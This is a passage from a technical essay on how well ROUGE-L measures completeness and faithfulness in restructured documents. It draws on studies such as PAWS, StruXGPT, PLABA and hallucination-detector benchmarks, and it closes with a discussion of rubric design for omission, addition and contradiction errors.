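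The loss is so large because ROUGE-L counts only one series of matching words in the same order and ignores every other match. Lin acknowledged this when introducing the metric. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "the gunman police killed" keeps both "the gunman" and "police killed", but only one of them counts. It scores 0.5, the same as "the gunman kill police". Lin also proposed ROUGE-S, which counts all pairs of words that keep their relative order, however far apart they are. It gives the first phrase 0.33 and the second 0.17. ROUGE-S would also reduce the scores of restructured documents less. When blocks are shuffled at random, two words from the same block always keep their relative order, and two words from different blocks keep it half the time, so the expected score stays above 0.5 for any number of blocks.

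### Why unrelated texts don't score zero

Real blocks do share words, mainly function words such as "the", "of" and "in". A common subsequence can include these from anywhere in the texts, as long as they occur in the same order. If two 1,000-word texts each contain "the" 60 times, their LCS is at least 60 words long and F1 is at least 0.06, whatever the texts are about. Other common words add to this. The effect persists in longer texts because the number of such matches grows roughly in proportion to length.

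Score and meaning can also disagree sharply in short texts. "The nurse sat by the door in the hall" and "The price of the shares fell in the spring" are unrelated, but they share the subsequence "the the in the" and score 0.44. Tavakolian and colleagues give a fair paraphrase with the same score: "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today".

A low ROUGE score has no fixed meaning. To interpret a score of 0.2 in a particular collection, an evaluator can score each rewrite against the wrong source, chosen at random from texts of similar length. If these mismatched pairs average 0.15, then 0.2 is barely above the score for unrelated texts.

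### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Copying most of a sentence but changing the word that matters produces the opposite error. Each row of the next table gives a source sentence, a faithful version and a false one, with F1 for both versions. The sentences about flights come from Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), *PAWS*, and the first two sentences about the car come from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026). The other sentences are invented.

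| Source | Faithful version | F1 | False version | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug was not approved for children | The drug lacks approval for children | 0.62 | The drug was approved for children | 0.92 |
| Give 5 mg twice a day | Administer 5 mg two times daily | 0.33 | Give 50 mg twice a day | 0.83 |
| The drug may cause headaches | Headaches are a possible side effect of the drug | 0.29 | The drug will cause headaches | 0.80 |
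| Smith sued Jones | Jones was sued by Smith | 0.25 | Jones sued Smith | 0.33 |
| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights to Florida from NYC | 0.55 | Flights from Florida to New York | 0.67 |
| Sam bought a new car from John | John sold his car to Sam | 0.15 | Sam sold a new car to John | 0.71 |

The false version scores higher in every row. In the first three rows, a single-word change removes a negation, alters a number or turns a possibility into a certainty. In the last three, the people or places swap roles. ROUGE-L does lower the score when words swap places, but the faithful version has to reorder words too. When "bought from" becomes "sold to", Sam and John have to change places for the sentence to stay true.

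These sentences are short, so each error lowers F1 by at least 0.08. In a long text, a single error barely changes the score. Replacing one word in a 1,000-word text leaves an LCS of 999, which lowers F1 by 0.001 to 0.999. Deleting a "not" lowers F1 by only half as much, to 2 × 999 / 1,999 = 0.9995, because the rewrite also gets shorter. Rounded to two decimals, as in the StruXGPT results, both scores are 1.00. Moving a correct 50-word paragraph from one end of the same text to the other lowers F1 by 0.05, as much as replacing 50 words with wrong ones.

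*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) planted specific defects in clinical notes and measured the effect on ROUGE-1. One defect moved a sentence, unchanged, from the doctor's assessment and plan into the patient's history. In the example shown, ROUGE-1 stayed the same because the note still contained exactly the same words. Another defect removed every mention of a detail, such as a dose or the side of the body, but left most of the wording intact. Deleting text at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081, so the metric can detect lost words, but the planted defects had close to no effect on it.

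The moved sentence would lower the ROUGE-L score. If a 15-word sentence moves a long way in a 300-word note, F1 falls by about 0.05. It would fall by the same amount if the sentence had moved to the section where it belonged, so an evaluator could not tell from the score whether the move was a mistake.

Grammar-correction researchers have a similar problem, since a corrected sentence consists mostly of copied words. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) explains that BLEU is a poor guide for this reason and that the field often scores only the edits. A program called ERRANT lists the changes between the original sentence and the model's version, then compares them with a human corrector's changes. Evaluators of restructured documents seldom have a human correction for every sentence, but they can still list the changes between the original and the model's version. The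 table that gives the length of the LCS can also show which words fall outside it, much as a file-comparison program marks differences. For a lightly edited text, a reader of that list will see the missing "not" immediately. For rewrite A, the list would contain 14 of the 18 source words and would be little use.

Papers sometimes still treat high overlap as evidence of shared meaning. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025) reports ROUGE-2 scores of 72 to 73 (out of 100) between the original sentences and their paraphrases, and concludes that the two have strong semantic alignment. The scores show only that the paraphrases kept most of the pairs of adjacent words. The paper also has better evidence, from human experts who rated 200 examples from each of the dataset's three parts.

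### PAWS, a test of word order

Zhang, Baldridge and He built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to find out whether language models had the same weakness. Many models of the time learned to recognise paraphrases from pairs of questions on Quora, a question-and-answer site. About 1,000 of those pairs contained exactly the same words in a different order. Only 20% of these differed in meaning, so a model could do well by treating shared words as proof of a paraphrase.

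PAWS contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which have the same meaning. To make pairs likely to differ in meaning, a program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the result if a language model scored it as plausible. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" To get more pairs with the same meaning, the researchers translated sentences into German and back, which tends to change the word order and replace a few words. Five people then judged each pair, and the final dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

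The task was easy for people. On the swapped pairs, individual judgments matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora sentences and 94.7% for Wikipedia sentences, and each judgment took about 24 seconds. The judges disagreed on a few pairs. One pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five judges said the meaning had changed.

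BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored over 90% on the Quora pairs after training on them, but only 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora sentences. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs were paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have done almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85%. A simpler model, given only the words in each sentence and not their order, learned nothing useful from the same examples.

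ROUGE-1 has the same weakness as that simpler model. It gives a perfect score to every pair made by swapping words, whether or not the meaning has changed. ROUGE-L is better in principle because it uses word order, but it can't learn which changes of order affect the meaning. It gives 0.67 to the question about good and bad people, and 0.75 to "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia", which mean the same. A threshold of 0.7 would separate these two pairs correctly, but it would reject both versions of the flights example, including the faithful one.

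PAWS is no longer a useful test of models, and it has its own faults. *ParaFusion* (2024) describes the human-labelled part as high quality but a considerable portion of the rest as noisy. This is consistent with how the researchers labelled an additional 656,000 pairs, using the method that produced each pair instead of human judges. PAWS also covers only half of the problem, because all its pairs have high word overlap. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collected paraphrases that share as few words as possible. Rewrite B resembles the non-paraphrases in PAWS, and rewrite A is closer to the paraphrases in the later work.

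### What ROUGE-L is good for

Some tasks call for exactly what ROUGE-L measures, the reuse of wording in the same order. Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, use it in a system that corrects false claims while changing as little as possible. The system generates several candidate corrections, adds the original claim to the list, and picks the text with the highest combined score:

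score = λ × entailment + (1 − λ) × ROUGE-L

A separate model provides the entailment part by estimating whether the evidence supports the candidate. ROUGE-L compares the candidate with the original claim, and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a ten-word claim contains one wrong word. The uncorrected claim might get 0.1 for entailment and 1 for ROUGE-L, for a total of 0.55. A version with only the wrong word replaced might get 0.9 for both, for a total of 0.90. A complete rephrasing with the right fact might get 0.9 for entailment and 0.3 for ROUGE-L, for a total of 0.60. ROUGE-L is higher for the small correction than for the complete rephrasing, but it is highest for the uncorrected claim, so the system depends on the entailment model to get the facts right.

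ROUGE-L can also check for side effects. *PRvL* (2025) tested models that remove personal information from documents. It used ROUGE and BLEU to measure whether the models had preserved the rest of the text, and explicitly not to measure how well they had removed the information. Leaving one name in a long document would barely lower the overlap score.

*Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) studied ways to store a document's content in a model's parameters and update it later. After changing one fact in each document, the researchers asked 704 questions whose answers should have stayed the same. They measured how well the model preserved the other facts by averaging the ROUGE-L recall of its answers. This suits short answers, for which the expected wording is known, but recall doesn't penalise extra words. An answer that repeated the right fact and then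 contradicted it could still get a perfect score. The researchers had an LLM judge check separately whether answers were equivalent in meaning.

ROUGE is also reasonable for matching extracts, though the results depend on the threshold. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), models had to extract statements on which two texts agreed or conflicted, and statements that appeared in only one text. An extracted statement counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference statement reached a set threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered the result of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, from 61.1 to 56.1 for agreements and from 48.6 to 44.8 for conflicts. The overall pattern stayed the same, so the comparison between models was more reliable than any single figure.

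For restructured documents, ROUGE-L is most useful for deciding which rewrites to read first. The right threshold depends on the task and the model, so looking for rewrites whose scores differ sharply from the rest of the batch makes more sense than setting a universal pass mark. If most of a model's rewrites have a recall between 0.55 and 0.75, a recall of 0.15 may mean the model stopped early, switched language or answered a question in the source instead of restructuring the document. A rewrite with recall and precision of 0.99 may be a plain copy.

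Precision well above recall, as in rewrite C, suggests that the rewrite left something out, and the reverse, as in rewrite D, suggests that it added something. Merging or splitting sentences can produce the same patterns, so a person still has to read the text to find out what happened.

Such a check catches large failures with little effort, but it would miss rewrite B. An evaluator who read only the rewrites with unusually low scores would start with A, find nothing wrong, and might never reach B, which reverses the advice about children. Also reading a random sample of high-scoring rewrites would give the evaluator some chance of finding errors like that.

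## How well ROUGE agrees with human judges

The four clinic rewrites are extreme cases. In an ordinary batch, the worst rewrites may come from weak models that also garble the wording, so low ROUGE-L scores could coincide with low human scores. To check, researchers score the same texts both ways and calculate the correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

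### The StruXGPT comparison

Liu, Fu and colleagues had five models restructure the same 200 passages, producing 1,000 rewrites. Seventeen annotators scored the rewrites from 0 to 5 for completeness, factuality (by which the researchers meant a correct three-layer structure) and "anti-hallucination" (the absence of invented content). The researchers also computed BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of the words.

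The last test measured whether the rewrites were useful by having LLaMA2-7B answer questions about research papers. The model scored 19.6 when it read the original texts, and the final column shows how much its score changed when it read the restructured texts instead. The F1 scores and human means are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Completeness | Factuality | Anti-hallucination | Human mean | BERTScore | Change in answers |
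|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.57 | 4.55 | 0.31 | +3.3 |
| StruXGPT, from Qwen-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 4.41 | 4.36 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 0.31 | +3.6 |
| StruXGPT, from LLaMA2-7B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.36 | 4.37 | 0.30 | +2.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 4.09 | 3.98 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 0.24 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.96 | 3.80 | 0.22 | −0.1 |

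Of the five models, LLaMA2-7B ranks first on ROUGE-L but fourth with human judges. The models ranked second to fourth on ROUGE-L each rank one place higher with the judges, and Qwen-7B is last in both rankings. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 12 / (5 × 24) = 0.4.

That figure could easily be due to chance, because 31 of the 120 possible orders of five models would match the human ranking at least this well. The order of the top three models is also uncertain, because their F1 scores are averages that differ by only about 0.01. But ROUGE-L clearly fails to distinguish LLaMA2-7B from Qwen-Max, which readers scored half a point apart. Leaving out the factuality score, which mostly concerns layout, doesn't change the human ranking.

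ROUGE recall ranks the models in the same order as human ratings of completeness, apart from two ties, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Precision has a correlation of only 0.05 with anti-hallucination, the human rating for avoiding invented content. Qwen-7B and the StruXGPT model trained from it both have a precision of 0.67, but people rated them 3.96 and 4.48 for anti-hallucination. Paraphrase and invention both lower precision, so the score can't separate the two models.

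BERTScore (0.97) and the change in the answers (0.9) both rank the models almost exactly as people do. Liu, Fu and colleagues concluded that the ROUGE-L scores didn't adequately reflect quality and relied on their annotators instead. They overstate one result by saying that both untrained small models scored below 4.0, although one of them, LLaMA2-7B, scored above 4 on two of the three scales.

### Ranking systems and ranking texts

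The StruXGPT table compares averages for whole models, so it can't show whether one rewrite with a recall of 0.7 is a better text than another with a recall of 0.4.

A system-level correlation compares each system's average score across all the documents. A text-level correlation uses the scores of individual texts. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) distinguishes two ways to calculate a text-level correlation. Researchers can correlate the scores within each document and average the results, or they can pool all the texts and correlate their scores at once.

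System-level and within-document correlations can be very different. Suppose ROUGE-L ranks systems X, Y and Z in that order on each of three documents. Readers give them 5, 3 and 1 on the first document, 4, 3 and 2 on the second, and 3, 4 and 5 on the third. The readers' averages are 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7, in the same order as ROUGE-L, so the system-level correlation is 1. The correlations within the documents are 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.33. Choosing by ROUGE-L would select the system readers rated highest overall, but on the third document it would select the text they rated lowest.

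*EVA-Score* (2024) reports a similar gap for summaries of long documents. On 50 examples, ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.16 at the text level and 0.80 at the system level. The higher figure is weak evidence because the paper calculates "system-level" correlation by averaging coefficients from separate datasets, which is not the usual meaning, and its published values look like rankings of only four items. In the same paper, annotators also chose the better of two summaries. ROUGE-1 matched their choice 57% of the time, not much better than chance, while pairs of annotators agreed 90% of the time.

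The best-known older test is SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with summaries by 23 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic metrics with the human ratings in SummEval and six other datasets using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

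On SummEval, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.55 with accuracy, 0.32 with coverage of the important content and 0.12 with coherence. A tau of 0.55 means the ROUGE-L and human rankings agree on about 78% of pairs. On the other datasets, tau with accuracy ranged from −0.06 for government reports to 0.60 for patents. Most systems in these datasets are old. Nguyen and colleagues describe their evaluation as reference-free, so they probably computed ROUGE against the source documents. That would make their results more relevant to rewriting than those of most summarisation studies, although a summary is far shorter than its source.

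One study suggests that shared wording is a fair sign of quality in patents, where changing a term can change the legal meaning. One model in the study turned "RIBS", the abbreviation for a way of synchronising radio equipment, into "bribs coordination". The argument is plausible, but the patent data covers only six systems, and none of its ROUGE correlations is statistically significant. Readers also gave low clarity scores to models that had earned high ROUGE scores by copying whole sentences.

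### Plain-language rewrites

The closest large comparison to restructuring comes from the biomedical track that *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* reviews. Systems rewrote 400 abstracts sentence by sentence for lay readers, and their task was to keep as much of the information as possible. The organisers scored the results against four human-written versions of each abstract. Experts then judged completeness and faithfulness, and the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the accuracy score. These are the seven systems in the first round of 2023:

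| System | ROUGE-L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoschAI_1 | 69.0 | 94.9 |
| MasonNLP_1 | 56.9 | 92.5 |
| BeeManc_1 | 56.5 | 75.0 |
| PLABA_2 | 51.9 | 89.3 |
| PLABA_1 | 46.8 | 94.9 |
| PT3M_1 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| PLABA_3 | 9.2 | 19.9 |

Two systems failed badly, and they have the two lowest ROUGE-L scores. Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and accuracy is 0.65, but it drops to 0.10 without the two failures. Of the two failures, PLABA_3 scores far below the other systems, but PT3M_1, which lost or distorted nearly everything, scores only four points below PLABA_1, which tied for the most accurate.

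In a second round, with different annotators, all six systems had an accuracy of about 90 or more, and the rank correlation between accuracy and ROUGE-L was 0.03. PLABA_1, a large model that the organisers prompted for the task, had the lowest ROUGE-L score of the six and the highest accuracy, 97.7. Two other systems, PLABA_4 and PLABA_5, which were trained on earlier human-written adaptations, scored about 70 on ROUGE-L. The organisers expected trained systems to do better on such metrics and warned that higher scores didn't necessarily mean better rewrites.

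The comparison is limited because ROUGE-L covered all 400 abstracts, while the experts judged accuracy on three sentences from each of 40. Scoring against human-written versions also favours rewrites that share the writers' house style, which scoring against the source would not do. The organisers had prepared four references per abstract to make the automatic metrics more robust, writing three themselves and hiring science writers for the fourth, but they found that metrics based on shared words still correlated poorly with the experts' judgments. Metrics designed for simplification did worst, and BERTScore did much better. For the 2024 round, the organisers produced no references and put the resources into more human evaluation.

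In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal sentences, most of the automatic metrics tested had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings of preserved meaning. This finding is about automatic metrics in general. The metrics also tended to rate sentences higher than people did, which is more dangerous than rating them too low because it lets bad simplifications through. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) found that existing metrics also correlated poorly with LLM judges on 1,040 simplifications, though agreement with a language model is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

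### Short answers and a fixed threshold

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the use of ROUGE-L in testing hallucination detectors, programs that try to recognise when a model has answered a question wrongly. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference answer is below 0.3.

Three annotators checked 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, had given to questions from Google searches. They counted refusals as wrong. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.80. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the same answers. The paper gives ratios, and only one set of counts for 200 answers fits them:

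| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Share of flagged answers that were wrong (precision) | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Share of wrong answers flagged (recall) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Precision and recall here measure how well each method flags wrong answers, not how many words two texts share. Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but the ROUGE threshold also rejected 100 answers that people accepted. The paper's abstract reports this correctly, but its account of the human study reverses it, saying that ROUGE has high precision but misses hallucinations.

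The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the figures don't show how either method performs on ordinary answers. The two didn't disagree on every answer, although an appendix describes the sample that way. If they had, exactly one of them would have flagged each answer, for a total of 200 flags, but there were 258. The sample is still unusual in that the judge accepted just over half of its answers, compared with 36% to 39% of Mistral's answers to the full set of questions.

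Most of the false alarms come from length. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model gave that year in a 12-word sentence, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 12) = 0.15, below the 0.3 needed to pass, and the answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, no answer longer than five words can reach 0.3. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes, with a score of 0.5 against "24 episodes". A restructured document is usually about as long as its source, so length would cause far fewer false alarms there, and the 0.40 doesn't apply to rewrites.

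ROUGE did better on the full data, about 11,600 questions from three question sets. Here the researchers used the judge's labels as the standard and measured each metric by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores worse than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 for random scoring).

| | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, no examples in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.77 |
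| Mistral-7B, no examples | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, five examples | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, five examples | 0.88 | 0.77 |

ROUGE had a higher AUROC than BERTScore in all four rows, and the highest of the five metrics in three of them. In the StruXGPT result, by contrast, BERTScore agreed with human judges much more closely than ROUGE did. ROUGE seems to rank short answers fairly well, and much of its disagreement with human judges comes from splitting the ranking at a score of 0.3.

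Bad labels can make a detector look better than it is. One common detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, its AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number, but relative to the ROUGE figure the drop is 31%. Using answer length alone as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.93 with ROUGE labels and 0.63 with the judge's, so a detector could do well on the ROUGE labels just by recognising long answers.

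A further experiment isolated this effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On the Google questions, detection appeared to improve from an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94 after one repetition and 0.96 after four. The other two question sets showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that repetition lowers an answer's F1 score. The answer "In 1813" scores 0.67 against "1813", but written five times in a row it scores 2 / (1 + 10) = 0.18. A correct answer can therefore be labelled a hallucination only because it is longer, and any detector that responds to length is scored as correct for flagging it.

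### Low overlap with the same meaning

A newer study shows how much similarity in wording and similarity in meaning can differ when capable models write freely. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gave five models short descriptions of 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. Each description contained the claim, who made it, and some context. The models stated what a reader would probably conclude from the message. Yi compared their answers with reference interpretations, first by ROUGE-L and then by whether the meaning was fully equivalent, partially equivalent or different.

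| Model | ROUGE-L | Fully equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 91% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.31 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.29 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.26 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.23 | 97% |

Claude Fable 5 has the lowest ROUGE-L score and the highest rate of equivalence. The rank correlation between the two measures across the five models is −0.67. A typical answer from the best model would fall below the ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3.

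Yi doesn't state whether people or a language model judged equivalence, so we can't tell from the study how well ROUGE agrees with human readers. The ROUGE-L ranking may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol. That model extracted the evidence for the dataset, and a model, apparently the same one, drafted the reference annotations before people checked them. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score could partly reflect references that share its phrasing.

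The standard of equivalence is also too loose for judging restructured documents. An answer counted as fully equivalent if it preserved the central point a reader would take away. A restructured report could lose a dosage, a date and an exception and still pass. The results are good evidence that a rewrite can have a low ROUGE-L score and still have the right meaning, but they don't show that 97% of Claude's rewrites of a long document would be complete.

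### When the two agree

ROUGE agrees with human judges best when the texts differ greatly in quality. In the biomedical track, two failed systems accounted for nearly all of the correlation, and in the StruXGPT comparison, the model that readers liked least also had the lowest ROUGE-L score. *References Matter* cites a 2019 study by Peyrard that found the same tendency, with metrics that correlate reasonably well on weak outputs diverging as the outputs get better. Old correlations are therefore a poor guide to current models, because a ROUGE score that could separate a broken system from a working one in 2019 may be unable to rank five systems that all work.

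Agreement is also higher when there is only one natural way to write the answer. For the Google questions in *The Illusion of Progress*, including five sample answers in the prompt encouraged Llama 3.1-8B to reply in a few words. The ROUGE threshold then accepted 28.1% of its answers and the judge 29.2%, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without the samples. The AUROC rose as well, which matters because similar totals don't prove that the two methods accepted the same answers. The researchers suspect that part of the improvement came from matching the format of the references.

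ROUGE's agreement with human judges is hard to predict, even within one kind of task. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings in one group of question-answering results and 0.24 in another. For questions asked in conversation, its correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.23 for ratings from a language model. An LLM judge therefore won't necessarily agree with people more closely than ROUGE does.

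The only direct evidence on restructured documents scored against their own source is the five averages in the StruXGPT table. They suggest that recall may help compare models on completeness and that precision does not indicate hallucination, but five models are too few to establish either. Liu, Fu and colleagues had human scores and ROUGE-L scores for the same 200 passages but did not report a text-level correlation. An evaluator who wants to use ROUGE-L on individual rewrites would need to have people score a sample from the same model and the same kind of document, then check the correlation text by text, because a high correlation between system averages would not be enough.

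## Writing a rubric for completeness, factuality and hallucination

Human scores can show whether ROUGE-L is useful on a given set of rewrites, but what each score means depends on its anchor, the rubric's description of that score. Liu, Fu and colleagues printed all their anchors in an appendix, so anyone can check what the 17 annotators had to look for.

### The StruXGPT anchors

This table paraphrases the anchors for the three scores:

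| Score | Completeness | "Factuality" | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Core content largely kept; two or three descriptive clauses or adverbials may be missing | Clear, standard structure with a suitable level of detail | Consistent with the original, nothing invented |
| 4 | A fifth of the sentences missing, or no opening and closing overview | Hierarchy kept, with stray spaces or line breaks; an occasional aspect has only one description or more than seven | Faithful overall, with a few added sentences |
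| 3 | Many sentences or paragraphs missing, or 40% of the sentences in each paragraph | Poor structure, such as no numbering, very long aspect names, everything under one aspect, or an aspect for every sentence | Considerable invention, such as large added sections of suggestions |
| 2 | More than half of the sentences missing | Basic structure kept, but numbering often missing and hierarchy not followed | Severe repetition or meaningless phrases |
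| 1 | Only a few key words or sentences left | No hierarchy at all | Mostly nonsense, with a few words or phrases from the original |
| 0 | Empty or completely hallucinated | The same | The same |

The "factuality" anchors cover numbering, spacing, heading length and the number of descriptions under each aspect, but not factual accuracy, so a correctly formatted list of false statements would get a 5. The column is still useful because the models' task was to produce a three-layer structure, but it should be called "structure". The order of its anchors is also doubtful, because a rewrite without numbering fits both 3 and 2, and the wording for 2 ("basic structure is preserved") sounds better than the wording for 3 ("poor structure").

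The completeness anchors are lenient. The paper's main text defines completeness as no loss of information, and the prompt included an instruction not to remove any description, yet a rewrite that loses a fifth of its sentences still gets a 4. The Wikipedia passages in the paper's data are 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), or perhaps 40 to 120 sentences, so a fifth is 8 to 24 sentences. The best average in the paper, 4.58, could mean that 42% of the rewrites got a 4 and the rest a 5. The top two anchors also leave a gap between them. A rewrite that drops one sentence in 50 has lost more than a few clauses but far less than a fifth of the text, so the annotator has to guess which score fits.

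In the anti-hallucination scale, the anchors from 5 down to 3 describe increasing amounts of invented text, but the anchor for 2 describes repetition and meaningless phrases. Repeating a fact isn't inventing one, yet a rewrite that states every fact three times could get a 2, while one with a large made-up section of advice gets a 3.

No anchor describes a rewrite that contradicts its source. A strict annotator could refuse to give such a rewrite a 5, because the top anchor requires content consistent with the original. But the lower anchors describe only extra, repeated or meaningless text, so the annotator would have to make up a score.

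### Scores for the four clinic rewrites

Applied literally, the anchors give the four rewrites of the clinic text these scores:

| Rewrite | Failure | Completeness | "Factuality" | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | Contradiction | 5 | 1 | 5, or perhaps 4 |
| C | Omission | 3 or 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | Addition | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Rewrite A gets a 3 for structure because it has headings but no numbers, and each sentence covers a separate aspect. The other three rewrites are plain prose and get a 1. The structure score does not depend on whether a rewrite is true.

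Rewrite C has lost one sentence in three, which is between the 20% loss that scores a 4 for completeness and the 40% loss that scores a 3. Rewrite D has one added sentence, which fits the anchor for 4 in the last column.

Rewrite B gets full marks for completeness because it keeps all three sentences. The missing "not" doesn't lower the score, since the top anchor allows two or three missing adverbials and traditional grammar classes "not" as an adverb. An annotator who looks for invented text will also give B a 5 for anti-hallucination, because it adds no sentences.

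The rubric works better than ROUGE-L, which gave A the lowest score of the four. Under the rubric, A scores as faithful in content, and C and D lose marks. But parents would read in one rewrite that an unapproved drug is approved, and that rewrite can tie with the faithful one on the two columns that concern content. Many annotators would notice the false statement and take off a point or more somewhere. They would be applying their own rules, and readers can't tell from the published averages how many did so or how much they took off.

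### A separate score for each failure

Annotators can score a rewrite more easily if each score covers one question. "Is the rewrite faithful?" combines several, because a rewrite can leave something out, add something or get something wrong. An annotator who finds one fault of each kind has to decide alone how to combine them into one score.

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare original sentences with simplified ones and give a separate label for each of three errors. An insertion adds information. In their example, a sentence about a trip gains a destination, Alaska, that isn't in the original. A deletion loses information, as when a sentence about buying a bagel yesterday becomes "I bought it". A substitution changes information, as when the number of cats in an animal shelter changes from 100 to 200.

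Insertions can be interpreted as errors of precision and deletions as errors of recall. ROUGE-L also uses precision and recall, but for words instead of information. Substitution covers any change to the information that alters the meaning, including contradictions.

The separate labels showed that Dress, an older neural model, deleted the main idea less often than professional writers did but changed facts far more often. In Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals had rewritten at several reading levels, 42.9% of the simplest sentences had lost the main idea through a deletion and 0.8% through a substitution. For Dress, the figures on Newsela were 32.1% and 15.9%. T5, a stronger model, made no substitutions that serious, though it made milder ones in 5.9% of its sentences.

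The study also casts doubt on a result from the StruXGPT comparison, in which BERTScore ranked the five models almost exactly as the annotators did. Devaraj and colleagues found that BERTScore's correlation with error severity was −0.75 for deletions, −0.40 for insertions and only −0.13 for substitutions. A good metric would correlate strongly and negatively with all three. BERTScore may have matched the StruXGPT annotators partly because their rubric didn't cover substitutions.

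Liu, Fu and colleagues could have taken the missing category from AttrScore, a dataset they used in another experiment in the same paper. AttrScore labels a statement as attributable to a reference text, contradictory to it, or extrapolatory, meaning that the reference neither supports nor refutes it. The false claim in rewrite B is contradictory, and the advice in rewrite D is extrapolatory.

Separate labels still need examples, because the boundaries between them aren't obvious. In one medical example from the simplification study, the original reports "no difference" in operating time or complication rates, while the model's version reports too little evidence to determine whether there was an important difference. Devaraj and colleagues use this to illustrate insertion, but it could just as well be labelled a contradiction, since finding no difference isn't the same as being unable to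 tell.

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, define their errors as sets of facts, which makes the overlaps easier to see. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the rewrite, and I the facts that are important for the intended reader. Two of their errors are:

loss of informative content = (S ∩ I) \ G

out-of-scope generation = G \ I

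The sign ∩ picks out the facts that are in both sets, and \ removes the second set's facts from the first. In simplification, the set of important facts, I, may exclude a technical detail and include a definition that the source lacks, so a writer can drop the detail and add the definition without making an error. In restructuring, the important facts are exactly those in the source, so I = S. The two errors are then omission, S \ G (facts in the source but not in the rewrite), and addition, G \ S (facts in the rewrite but not in the source).

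These formulas count one mistake in rewrite B twice. B's false claim about children is in G but not in S, and the true claim is in S but not in G, so the missing "not" counts as both an addition and an omission. Vendeville and colleagues also label facts that contradict the source as faithfulness hallucinations, so this one mistake would get three labels. To prevent this, a rubric should tell annotators to look for contradictions first and to count each one only as a contradiction.

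### How many errors, and how bad

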